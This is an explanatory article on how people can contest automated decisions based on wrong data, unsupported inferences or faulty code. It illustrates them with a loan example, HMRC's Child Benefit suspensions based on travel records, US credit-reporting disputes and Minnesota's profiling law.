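# Contesting automated decisions: wrong data, unsound inferences and faulty algorithms

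## How automated decisions go wrong and what it means to contest one

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that an organisation makes mainly on the basis of software's output. Banks use automated decisions to grant or refuse credit, welfare agencies to pay or stop benefits, and health insurers to approve or refuse treatment. The person is the decision subject, and the organisation responsible for the decision is the decision-maker. Some software applies written rules, such as an income limit for a benefit. Other software uses a statistical model, fitted to records of past cases, to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay. In data protection law, profiling is the automatic use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

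To contest an automated decision is to argue that it is wrong and that the decision-maker should review or reverse it. The person may dispute the facts on record, the conclusion the software drew from them, or the rule or model that turned that conclusion into an outcome. What evidence the person needs, and who holds it, depends on which of these is wrong.

### A loan application, step by step

Suppose Marta applies to a bank for a loan. She has two part-time jobs, both on permanent contracts, which pay €1,440 and €1,560 a month, or €3,000 together. She pays €900 a month on existing debts. These recorded facts are the input data. The bank's software draws two inferences from them, which are conclusions that are not directly in the records. The first is that her debt-to-income ratio is 30 per cent (€900 divided by €3,000), and the second is that her income is steady, since both contracts are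 permanent.

A model then converts the inferences into a score, which the bank treats as the probability that she will repay. In this invented model, every applicant starts at 0.98. The software subtracts 0.4 times the debt-to-income ratio, and a further 0.13 if the applicant's income is unsteady. Marta's score is 0.98 − (0.4 × 0.30) = 0.86. The bank has set its threshold, the score at which the decision changes from refusal to approval, at 0.80, so Marta gets the loan.

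Real credit models have many more inputs, and developers estimate the weights from data, but the sequence is the same. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes lending this way: the bank uses recorded features to estimate the probability of something it wants to know but cannot observe, then compares the estimate with a threshold.

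### Three grounds for contesting

**A wrong or missing record.** Suppose the bank never received the data on Marta's second job. Her income on file is €1,440, her debt-to-income ratio is 62.5 per cent, and her score falls to 0.73, so the bank refuses the loan. A false entry could have the same effect. If the file still contained a loan of €975 a month that she had paid off, her debts would appear to be €1,875 a month, and the ratio would again be 62.5 per cent.

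**A conclusion that the record does not support.** Now suppose that every record is correct and complete, but the software classes the income of anyone with two employers as unsteady. It subtracts 0.13, and Marta again scores 0.73. She cannot fix this by correcting her data. She objects that having two employers does not make an income unsteady when both contracts are permanent.

A conclusion can also hold for most people and fail for one of them. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue. It gives Yaojun, a vegan, a high-risk prediction. This seems reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and iron deficiency can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue does not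 apply to him. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has to show that he probably belongs to the other 5 per cent. That takes some medical knowledge, which many people subject to automated decisions lack.

**The rule or model may be badly built or wrongly coded.** Suppose the bank has both of Marta's jobs on file, but its code reads only the first employer listed. The calculation then uses €1,440 and gives a score of 0.73. The threshold can also be wrong. If an employee typed 0.88 instead of 0.80, the bank would refuse Marta even though her score of 0.86 was correct. A model can also be bad when the code has no errors, because its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. Huang and Grote give the example of health care costs, which may be a poor measure of how much care people need.

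The table sets the correct decision beside three of these errors.

| | Correct decision | Missing record | Unsupported inference | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income on file | €3,000 | €1,440 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Monthly income in the calculation | €3,000 | €1,440 | €3,000 | €1,440 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 30% | 62.5% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Inference about income | Steady | Steady | Unsteady | Steady |
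| Score | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Outcome | Approval | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

These kinds of error can overlap. An unsupported inference about Marta usually comes from a rule that somebody wrote and the software applies to everybody. She needs facts about her own income to challenge the inference, but challenging the code also means finding out what the software does with those facts.

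A refusal can also be mistaken when nothing has malfunctioned. If the bank's probabilities are accurate, about 73 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.73 would repay, yet the bank turns all 100 away. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the threshold as a choice about how much of this error to accept. They think a person whom the system misjudges should still be able to get the decision reversed if she can prove the error, because the bank aims to lend to people who will repay. An applicant who thinks the 0.80 threshold is too strict is instead objecting to the bank's policy. Discrimination, where the outcome depends on race, sex or another protected characteristic, is a separate ground with its own body of law.

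### Contesting, recourse and explanation

Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time, while accepting the present decision as correct. A rejected applicant might pay off a debt and reapply. Someone who contests a decision believes it was wrong when the bank made it. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes cooperation, whereas a contest is adversarial because the decision-maker may not want the error found, since it could lose trust or face liability. They also distinguish both from justifying a model, which concerns whether an organisation should use the model at all; a model with an excellent track record can still be wrong about Marta.

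Advice on recourse can hide an error. Banks can give this advice as a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the case of the missing job, the bank could truthfully tell Marta that it would have approved her if her debt payments had been €252 a month lower. She might spend a year reducing them, get the loan, and never learn that the bank had overlooked half her income. The bank could also truthfully tell her that it would have approved her at a ratio of 45 per cent or less. That would alert her to the error at once, because she can work out that her ratio is 30 per cent.

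Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, a mortgage applicant whose bank rejects her because of her debt-to-income ratio. The ratio might be wrong because of a clerical error, out-of-date records or a wrong formula. The right counterfactual would show her that something is wrong, but such errors tend to be random, so nobody can ensure that she receives the right one. Huang and Grote think it is easier and safer for the bank to show her the record and ask her to confirm it. That works for clerical errors and old data, but it would not expose a wrong formula, because the record would look correct.

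*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes explaining why a decision came out as it did from contesting whether it was correct. A person who learns that her score was 0.73 has an explanation of a sort, but she cannot verify the figure, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. In Marta's case, all three errors in the table lead to the same 0.73, and so would a correct assessment of somebody whose debt burden really was high. Learning the threshold as well would show her how far she fell short, but not whether she should have fallen short at all.

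Stewart proposes that decision subjects should be able to run what-if queries, in which they choose new inputs and the system runs again on them. Marta could enter both jobs. A new score of 0.86 would point to a gap in the bank's records, while another 0.73 would mean that any fault lies later in the process. Even with good evidence, Stewart notes, a person may have no way to appeal, may face an appeal with no clear criteria for success, or may win and find that nobody corrects the record.

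### How much evidence is enough

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. The triggering standard is met when there is enough evidence of error to require a review, and the overturn standard when there is enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the less demanding triggering standard, so a person needs to show only a serious possibility of error to get a review. How much evidence that takes depends on the institution and the law that applies.

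When the bank's file is missing a job, the applicant needs little more than a payslip from the second employer to contest the refusal. Because the file lists only one employer, the payslip should trigger a review. The bank then reruns the application with the right income, gets 0.86, and no longer has a reason to refuse.

The gap between the standards is wider for the other two errors. Marta's contracts are enough to raise a doubt about the inference that her income is unsteady, but before the bank reverses its decision, a reviewer has to agree that they outweigh whatever pattern led the bank to distrust people with two jobs. That is a matter of judgement, and statistics may support the bank's inference. In the case of the faulty code, Marta calculates 30 per cent where the bank has 62.5, and the difference ought to prompt someone to investigate. To find the cause, someone has to inspect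 the code or at least redo the calculation by hand under the rule the bank meant to apply, and Marta can do neither without the bank's help.

### The main legal routes

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains three rights relevant to contesting automated decisions. Article 15 gives people access to the personal data an organisation holds about them, and Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data filled in. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand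 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The regulation specifies very little about how such a contest should run. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a similar right in the United States and distinguish two ways of drafting one. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) recounts, a contestation "rule" sets details such as notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance, while a contestation "standard" states only that the right exists and leaves the procedure to others. Article 22 is a standard. It sets no deadline for an answer and no test for when a challenge should succeed, and European courts have had to settle much of its meaning case by case.

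People can use constitutional and administrative law to challenge decisions by public bodies. The US Constitution forbids a state to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law, which generally includes a chance to contest the decision. Courts in many countries also offer judicial review, which tests whether a public body acted lawfully. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) distinguishes judicial review from merits review in Australia, where a merits reviewer re-examines the facts and can make a new decision, but a court on judicial review can only send the matter back to the original decision-maker.

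Consumer law offers a narrower right to dispute. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies to disclose adverse decisions and provides a procedure for disputing the information behind them.

### What people want to be able to contest

In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on a proposed ethics framework for AI. One of its principles was that people should be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed the principle or related ideas such as appeal and redress. The submissions came from companies, universities, public bodies, community groups and individuals.

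Many submitters wanted to go beyond the government's wording and let people challenge an algorithm's design, including its training data and decision rules, as well as how an organisation uses the system and what part staff play in the decision. Microsoft thought "the algorithm" too narrow a target and preferred "the AI system". Several submitters conceded that an individual would struggle to challenge the design of a system too complex or secret to inspect. Submitters agreed more about process, and most of their proposals copied existing complaints procedures, ombudsmen and courts. Many also asked for human review, in which a person with the authority and information to change the outcome reconsiders the case. Lyons and colleagues doubt that procedures built to catch human errors will always suit algorithmic ones. They also point out that most submissions came from academia and the private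 sector, so the people worst affected by automated decisions had little input.

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. Each received an invented letter from the city, which accused them of letting their home illegally and mentioned that an AI system had helped to detect it. The researchers based the scenario on software that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use. All 21 wanted first of all to know why the system had picked them out. A list of factors with numerical weights, such as +3.87 for the street code, did not satisfy them. "Don't give me these numbers," said one participant, who asked instead which rules they had broken.

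What participants would contest depended on what they thought had gone wrong and how much they knew about AI. A participant who held a licence for the rental expected to settle the matter by showing it. Some questioned the software itself only when they imagined that they had never rented out the home, because they saw no easy way to prove that. Participants who knew little about AI would mostly dispute whether the decision was correct, whether the city had proof and whether it could lawfully use AI for this purpose. Those who had worked on fairness in AI would also dispute the choice of factors, their weights and how developers had built the model. Participants thought it more feasible to challenge the system as a whole in a group, comparing their cases and looking for the same mistake.

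## Child benefit stopped on faulty travel records in the United Kingdom

Child Benefit is a weekly payment that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, makes to about 6.9 million families. In 2026-27 it is £27.05 for a first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants generally have to be present and ordinarily resident in the UK. HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years if the family emigrates without telling HMRC.

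Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants because Home Office travel records suggested they had left the country. Most turned out to be eligible. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office's investigation for Parliament, covers the scheme from its pilot in 2024 to its relaunch in March 2026.

### From a flight record to a stopped payment

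HMRC sent the Home Office each claimant's name, date of birth, home address and National Insurance number. The Home Office looked for the same people in airline data, most of it Advance Passenger Information, which airlines submit before a flight. If someone appeared to have flown out and stayed away for at least 12 weeks, the Home Office returned the name to HMRC as a match.

HMRC then removed some matches, such as claimants who had died, had stopped claiming or were crown servants posted abroad. In the pilot, experienced staff also searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If a claimant still had a job in the UK, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. It suspended everyone else's payments immediately and wrote to them, giving them a month to send proof of residence. Claimants who satisfied HMRC received the withheld payments, and those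 who did not reply lost the benefit.

HMRC changed this process before the 2025 rollout. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the PAYE check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A workshop of operational and policy staff therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. Nobody formally assessed the risk. The travel search also grew from the previous 12 months to five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout began.

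New enquiries rose from a few hundred a week in August to 5,240 in the week of 20 October. Calls from claimants increased through October, and journalists and MPs took up their cases. At the end of the month HMRC stopped opening enquiries and began running a simpler PAYE check on the ones it had already opened.

### Errors in the travel records

Some of the recorded departures never happened. Advance Passenger Information includes people who cancelled late or missed their flight, so an abandoned holiday can look like a departure with no return. The Belfast news site The Detail, in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, described a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

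In other cases the family did leave the UK, but HMRC had no record of their return. HMRC used only flight data, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel seemed never to have come back. The same happened to people from Northern Ireland who flew home to Dublin and crossed the land border. The *Supplementary submission* (2025) by the3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, attributes many of the errors to such journeys and says that others involved dual nationals.

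Some return journeys were missing from the records even when travellers flew both ways. Simon Pilbrow took his wife and two children to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from and back to Heathrow. HMRC later told him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. The National Audit Office also lists travel records attributed to the wrong person, an error that occurs in American consumer files too.

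### Why a missing return is weak evidence

HMRC's inference had a separate fault. The absence of a recorded return to the UK is good evidence of emigration only if the records would almost certainly have shown a return if the person had made one.

Suppose 1,000 families fly abroad, of whom 10 emigrate and 990 come home. The 10 who emigrate have no recorded return. If the data miss 1 per cent of real returns, about 10 of the families who came home have no recorded return either, so a family without one is about as likely to be at home as abroad. If the data miss 10 per cent, 99 families at home have no recorded return, and only 10 of the 109 families without one, or 9 per cent, have emigrated.

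Northern Ireland resembled the second case. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that HMRC had investigated 826 claimants there and found 82 ineligible, or 10 per cent. His figures imply that about 40 per cent of those investigated in the rest of the UK were ineligible. The pilot probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, so it gave little warning of this difference.

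Even proof that someone had moved abroad would not always have shown that their entitlement had ended. Some people who move to European countries keep it under the agreement on the UK's withdrawal from the EU, and others keep it under social security treaties. The rollout also affected claims for children born after the parent's supposed absence.

HMRC knew that the data were limited. The Home Office had advised it not to determine residence from the data alone, and a senior HMRC official, Jonathan Athow, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the data "should only be the start of an inquiry". In 2025, however, HMRC stopped payments when it opened an inquiry.

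### What a match proved

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match HMRC investigated, including those the PAYE check cleared. The figures are for April 2026.

| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
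| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

On these figures, a match in the rollout meant a 38 per cent chance that the claimant was ineligible. If all 628 undecided cases had also proved ineligible, the figure would have been just under 41 per cent. By 27 July 2026 only about 100 cases were still open, and Marks put the figure at 39 per cent. So if HMRC knew only that a claimant had been matched, the claimant was more likely to be eligible than not.

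The true share could be lower, because HMRC ended the claims of people who never replied. In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that 5,600 people had not responded and were "deemed to have left the country". According to his later figures, HMRC had confirmed about 1,000 claimants ineligible by the end of December and 9,600 by the end of February, while the number confirmed eligible rose by only 900. Neither he nor the National Audit Office separates people who did not reply from people whom HMRC found ineligible on other evidence. Not replying is some evidence of emigration, since someone abroad may never see the letter, but a person who has moved house or is in hospital may also miss it. For every 1,000 of these claimants who still qualified, the true share is about four percentage points lower.

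It could also be higher. From late October HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and its simplified PAYE check favoured claimants, so some people who had left may have kept their benefit. HMRC thinks the telephone confirmations explain why the ineligible share fell from 54 to 38 per cent. The removal of the early PAYE check cannot explain the fall, because both columns of the table include the people cleared by that check. The longer search period may have contributed, since five years of travel give more chances for a return journey to be missing from the records.

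If HMRC had run even its simplified PAYE check first, it would have opened 18,467 enquiries instead of 23,794. It would have found the claimant ineligible in about 49 per cent of them, compared with 61 per cent in the pilot.

The pilot also shows how a fairly accurate test can be wrong about many of the people it picks out. HMRC drew the pilot's 200,000 claimants at random. The matching wrongly picked out 1,938 eligible claimants, about 1 per cent of all those eligible. But only about 1 per cent of the sample turned out to be ineligible on this ground, so there were almost as many wrong matches as right ones.

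### How many families lost payments wrongly

Press reports gave different totals, partly because HMRC was still working through the cases and partly because it miscounted. The 63 per cent in The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* corresponds to the 14,994 claimants HMRC had listed as eligible by the end of November 2025. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) gave the total for the end of December as 17,048, or 71 per cent.

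Both totals were too high. HMRC had included people it had assessed but never opened an enquiry into, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter from Marks. The corrected totals are 12,800 for December and 13,700 for the end of February. The second matches the number of families in The Detail's report on the relaunch.

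The audit's count of 8,829 claimants confirmed as eligible is lower because it excludes the 5,327 whom the PAYE check cleared, although HMRC had also stopped their payments without warning. The two groups add up to 14,156, and by late July HMRC's total had reached about 14,400.

### What parents had to prove

As evidence, HMRC asked for tickets for the return journey, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a family doctor. Parents who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) also received a 14-page form with 73 questions, while those who had travelled elsewhere received a seven-page form with 18. HMRC had lengthened the European form to identify people with rights under the withdrawal agreement, but sent it untested to everyone who had travelled to the area, including British citizens. HMRC believes that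 most claimants in the rollout received the long version.

Such evidence can be hard to produce. A family that cancelled its holiday has no return ticket, and one that drove home from Dublin airport may have nothing that records the border crossing. Few people keep boarding passes for five years. Bank statements show only that somebody used an account, and a school letter shows only where the child was, so a parent may need several documents to make a convincing case. The Home Office holds data on entries to the UK, but not in the systems it uses to share data. HMRC in effect reversed the burden of proof, as the Australian government did in its Robodebt scheme.

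HMRC already held the PAYE records that cleared the most people without any effort on their part. By mid-November it had used them to restore 5,327 payments automatically. For these claimants, the records were overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the system never considered and that would change the decision. They could not help self-employed parents, whose earnings do not appear in PAYE.

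Many others needed only a telephone call after HMRC relaxed its rules. It is hard to tell which documents persuaded HMRC. The Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that HMRC could not completely separate the people it had cleared through PAYE from those who had sent in evidence.

A parent whose benefit HMRC had ended could ask it to review the decision, a step called mandatory reconsideration, and could then appeal. The deadline for requesting a reconsideration is one month from the decision, though Citizens Advice's *Challenging a Child Benefit decision* explains that HMRC can accept a late request within 13 months if there is a good reason. Between March and July 2026, the number of claimants listed as ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300 as HMRC reconsidered cases.

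### HMRC's case for the scheme and the March 2026 changes

HMRC estimates that it lost £270 million to Child Benefit fraud and error in 2024-25, or 2 per cent of its spending on the benefit. Unreported moves abroad are among the most common causes. HMRC could regularly ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility instead of using travel data, but it told The Detail that using the data as a "risk indicator" meant contacting fewer than 2 per cent of claimants.

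The pilot supported this argument. HMRC found that 61 per cent of the claims it checked were ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit checks, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. It expected the full scheme to save £366 million over five years and to return about £14 for every pound spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually wants.

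HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million. It had assumed £128 million for the first year, based on a plan to investigate more people. The £60 million figure is correct only if HMRC was right about the claims it ended, including those of people who never replied. Marks now expects the long-term savings to be lower than forecast. HMRC apologised to claimants and backdated the payments it restored, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

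The second rollout began in March 2026. HMRC now checks PAYE records before it contacts anyone. Claimants have a month to reply before it suspends their payments, and another month before it decides whether to end them. It asks for travel documents and bank statements but no longer for letters from schools or doctors. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data matching. HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic, as well as children born after the absence. A claimant who was away for less than eight weeks can sign a declaration.

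By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under this process and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That share may rise, as it did in the first rollout, when HMRC cleared eligible claimants early and took longer over the rest. The ineligible share then rose from 8 per cent in December to 41 per cent in February.

### Whether the UK rules on automated decisions apply

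In February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Like the old article, the new ones cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 22A, such a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

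Article 22B keeps tight limits on solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For most other data, organisations may now take these decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, and add to the safeguards.

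HMRC denies that it makes automated decisions of this kind. It told the National Audit Office that staff opened the enquiries, suspended payments manually and interpreted claimants' evidence before ending entitlement. An earlier letter, quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), made the narrower claim that HMRC takes no automated decisions "to end entitlement".

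The answer may differ for each decision in the process. Opening an enquiry has little effect if the payments continue. Suspending payments cuts a family's income, which is probably a significant effect, and the matching is arguably profiling, since the GDPR's definition includes analysing a person's location or movements. The answer then depends on whether the official could reach a different conclusion from the software's. In 2025 the temporary staff had no PAYE check to carry out before suspending a payment. HMRC said that staff took account of circumstances such as requests for more time, but claimants could hardly have asked for more time before the letter announcing the suspension arrived. If staff suspended payments for nearly every match left after the basic exclusions, they had little involvement in the decision.

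The 2025 suspensions predate the new articles, so the old Article 22 applied to them. In the second rollout, a PAYE check comes first, which makes human involvement easier to show. Human involvement is doubtful when a claimant does not reply and an official has only the match and the lack of a reply to consider. If Article 22C covers such a decision, the claimant can demand that a person review it, but the article does not oblige HMRC to keep paying in the meantime.

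### The duty to make sufficient inquiry

Another argument, from public law, applies whether a person or a computer took the decision. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Lawyers call this the Tameside duty. The public body decides how much to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

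A parent whose payments HMRC suspended in 2025 would have a good deal of evidence to support a challenge. HMRC knew that the travel data were unreliable on their own, held employment records that could correct many of the errors, and had used those records in the pilot to exclude 12 per cent of the matches. It dropped this early check because of staffing and did not assess the consequences. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had suspended payments to more eligible claimants than it needed to, but did not decide whether HMRC had acted lawfully.

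HMRC could argue that the suspension was a step in its inquiry and that its letter asked for the relevant information. Child Benefit law lets it suspend payments when there appears to be a question over eligibility, and a match raises one. Ending the benefit on a match alone is harder to defend, because HMRC then has to conclude that the claimant is no longer entitled. If a parent had not replied, a court would probably ask how HMRC had tried to reach them and whether it had checked its own records first. If the parent won, the court would normally quash the decision and leave HMRC to decide again after a proper inquiry.

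## Disputing a consumer file and questioning a profile in the United States

An American whose loan application fails may have to send evidence to a company other than the lender, whereas parents who lost Child Benefit had to send theirs to the authority that had stopped the payments. This is because lenders rely on records that others keep. Consumer reporting agencies such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion collect information about people's debts and payments, and sell it in consumer reports to lenders, landlords, insurers and employers. In law, the businesses that supply the information are called furnishers.

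The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a federal statute of 1970, regulates the agencies that compile consumer reports, the furnishers that supply them with data and the businesses that buy the reports. It gives consumers a detailed procedure for correcting inaccurate records, but hardly any way to challenge a conclusion drawn from accurate ones. Minnesota and a few other states have recently created rights to question such conclusions.

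### The dispute procedure, step by step

Suppose Marta, the loan applicant from the earlier example, lives in the United States, and her file still lists the loan she has paid off. If a lender refuses her even partly because of a consumer report, it must send her an adverse action notice. The notice must include the name of the agency that supplied the report and explain her rights to request a free copy of her file within 60 days and to dispute what is in it. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must also include the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Employers need a job applicant's written permission before they order a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

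Marta then asks the agency for her file and proves her identity. The agency must disclose the information in the file, where it came from and who has recently bought a report on her.

To dispute the old loan, she tells the agency which entry is wrong and why. The FCRA does not require documents, but the agency can dismiss a dispute as frivolous if she gives too little information to investigate, so she should enclose the lender's letter confirming her last payment. She can also write to the lender that furnished the entry, but she should still write to the agency, because she can sue the lender for a poor investigation only if the agency has notified it of the dispute.

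The agency has 30 days to reinvestigate, or up to 45 if Marta sends more relevant information during that time. Within five business days it must pass the dispute and her evidence to the furnisher, which has to investigate and report back. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a case about credit cards fraudulently opened in a student's name, a federal appeals court held that an agency may have to look beyond its original source rather than just repeat the furnisher's answer.

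The agency must correct or delete any entry that is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. This favours the consumer, because the agency has to remove a debt that nobody can confirm, whereas HMRC ended the benefit of parents who did not prove that they lived in the UK. If the furnisher wrongly confirms the debt, the entry stays, but Marta can add a short statement of her side to the file. If she wins, she can ask the agency to send the correction to anyone who received her report in the past six months, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment.

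The last step is a lawsuit, which she must bring within two years of discovering the violation and five years of the violation itself. A negligent company owes her compensation for her losses and her legal costs. If the company broke the law wilfully, she can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, and the court can add punitive damages.

### What the credit reporting law leaves out

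Marta's dispute triggers a review of the record, but it does not oblige the lender to reconsider its refusal. After the agency deletes the old loan, she has to apply again and hope that the same terms are still available.

Consumers also have no right to inspect the scoring model. The agency must disclose the file, but not "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". A separate provision lets consumers obtain a credit score, its possible range and the main factors behind it, but not the formula or the weights. Another federal statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the lender's specific reasons, again without a procedure for disputing them. If the bank refused Marta because it classes anyone with two employers as having unsteady income, she would find two correct entries in her file and nothing to dispute. She also has no right to run what-if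 queries. EU law entitles people to a fuller explanation of a score than US law does.

Courts have also excluded some disputes about the records. In *Denan v. Trans Union* (2020), borrowers argued that their loans from online lenders owned by Native American tribes were void because the interest rates broke state law, and that TransUnion should therefore not report the debts. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against them, reasoning that the validity of the debts was a legal question that a credit agency has neither the power nor the competence to settle.

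The appeals court in New York rejected a fixed line between legal and factual disputes in *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023). TransUnion had reported that a woman leasing a car owed a large payment at the end of the lease, but she said she would owe it only if she chose to buy the car. The court let her case continue and asked whether the agency could objectively and readily verify the information. That test covers questions an agency can settle by reading a contract, but probably not whether two part-time jobs make an income unsteady.

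Furnishers may have to do more. In *Gross v. CitiMortgage* (2022), the appeals court in San Francisco held that a mortgage company had to investigate a borrower's claim that state law had cancelled his debt. This division of labour seems sensible, since a lender ought to know whether somebody still owes it money.

### False matches with a government watch list: *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer's credit check included an alert from TransUnion that his name matched one on a list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The list covers terrorists, drug traffickers and others American companies may not do business with. A salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought the car in her own name.

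TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, which is bound to produce false matches when many people share a name. Suppose 300 Americans have the same first and last name as one man on the list. At most one of them can be that man, so the alert is wrong for at least 299. Also comparing dates of birth would remove nearly all of these errors. If the 300 birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, the chance that even one of the innocent people shares the listed man's exact date of birth is only about 1 in 70.

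TransUnion had reason to know this, because in *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010) another federal appeals court had ruled against it over a match between a woman born in 1944 and a Colombian on the list born in 1971. In Ramirez's case, Justice Clarence Thomas noted that the company could not confirm that any alert it had sold was accurate.

When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent him a copy without the alert. The next day, the company told him about the possible match in a separate letter but did not explain how to dispute it. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent similar letters in the first seven months of 2011. They claimed that the company had failed to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, had not disclosed their complete files and had left out the required summary of their rights. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court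 reduced to about $40 million.

The US Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2021 that most of the class could not sue for damages in federal court. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so the majority held that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury as well as a breach of the statute. To decide what counts as concrete, it looked for a similar harm that American courts had traditionally recognised. The closest was defamation, which requires someone to communicate the false statement to another person.

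TransUnion had sent reports with the alert to potential creditors for 1,853 members of the class, so they could sue over its careless matching. For the other 6,332, the parties had agreed that no creditor received the alert in the period covered by the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. He accepted that a risk of future harm might justify an order to correct the files, but not damages for harm that had not happened. Only Ramirez could sue over the letters TransUnion had sent to class members, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened them or would have acted differently if TransUnion had sent the right ones.

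In dissent, Thomas thought the risk was serious enough, since the company had sold false alerts about nearly a quarter of the class in seven months. He also argued that Congress had created a personal right to an accurate file and that violating that right was a sufficient injury. He noted that state courts, which the federal limit does not bind, might still hear such claims.

The majority's distinction fits the purpose of damages, but it weakens the incentive to fix records early. The same software had produced the same kind of faulty alert for all 8,185 people. Whether one of them could sue depended on whether a creditor had asked for a report, which had nothing to do with how careful TransUnion had been.

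### Minnesota's right to question a profile

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, which took effect on 31 July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling as well as the data behind it. The act's lead author, Representative Steve Elkins, called the right to question a profile "one of our unique provisions" in *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025).

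*Consumer Personal Data Rights*, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' official text, gives people rights when a company profiles them to help make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. They can question the result, learn why the profiling led to the decision and review the personal data used. If feasible, the company must also explain what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do next time. If the decision turns out to rest on inaccurate data, they can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

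The right to question a profile applies whether or not a human makes the decision. It covers "decisions" of any kind, while another paragraph of the same section lets people opt out of profiling for "automated decisions". A company therefore cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the software's result, as it might under European rules on solely automated decisions.

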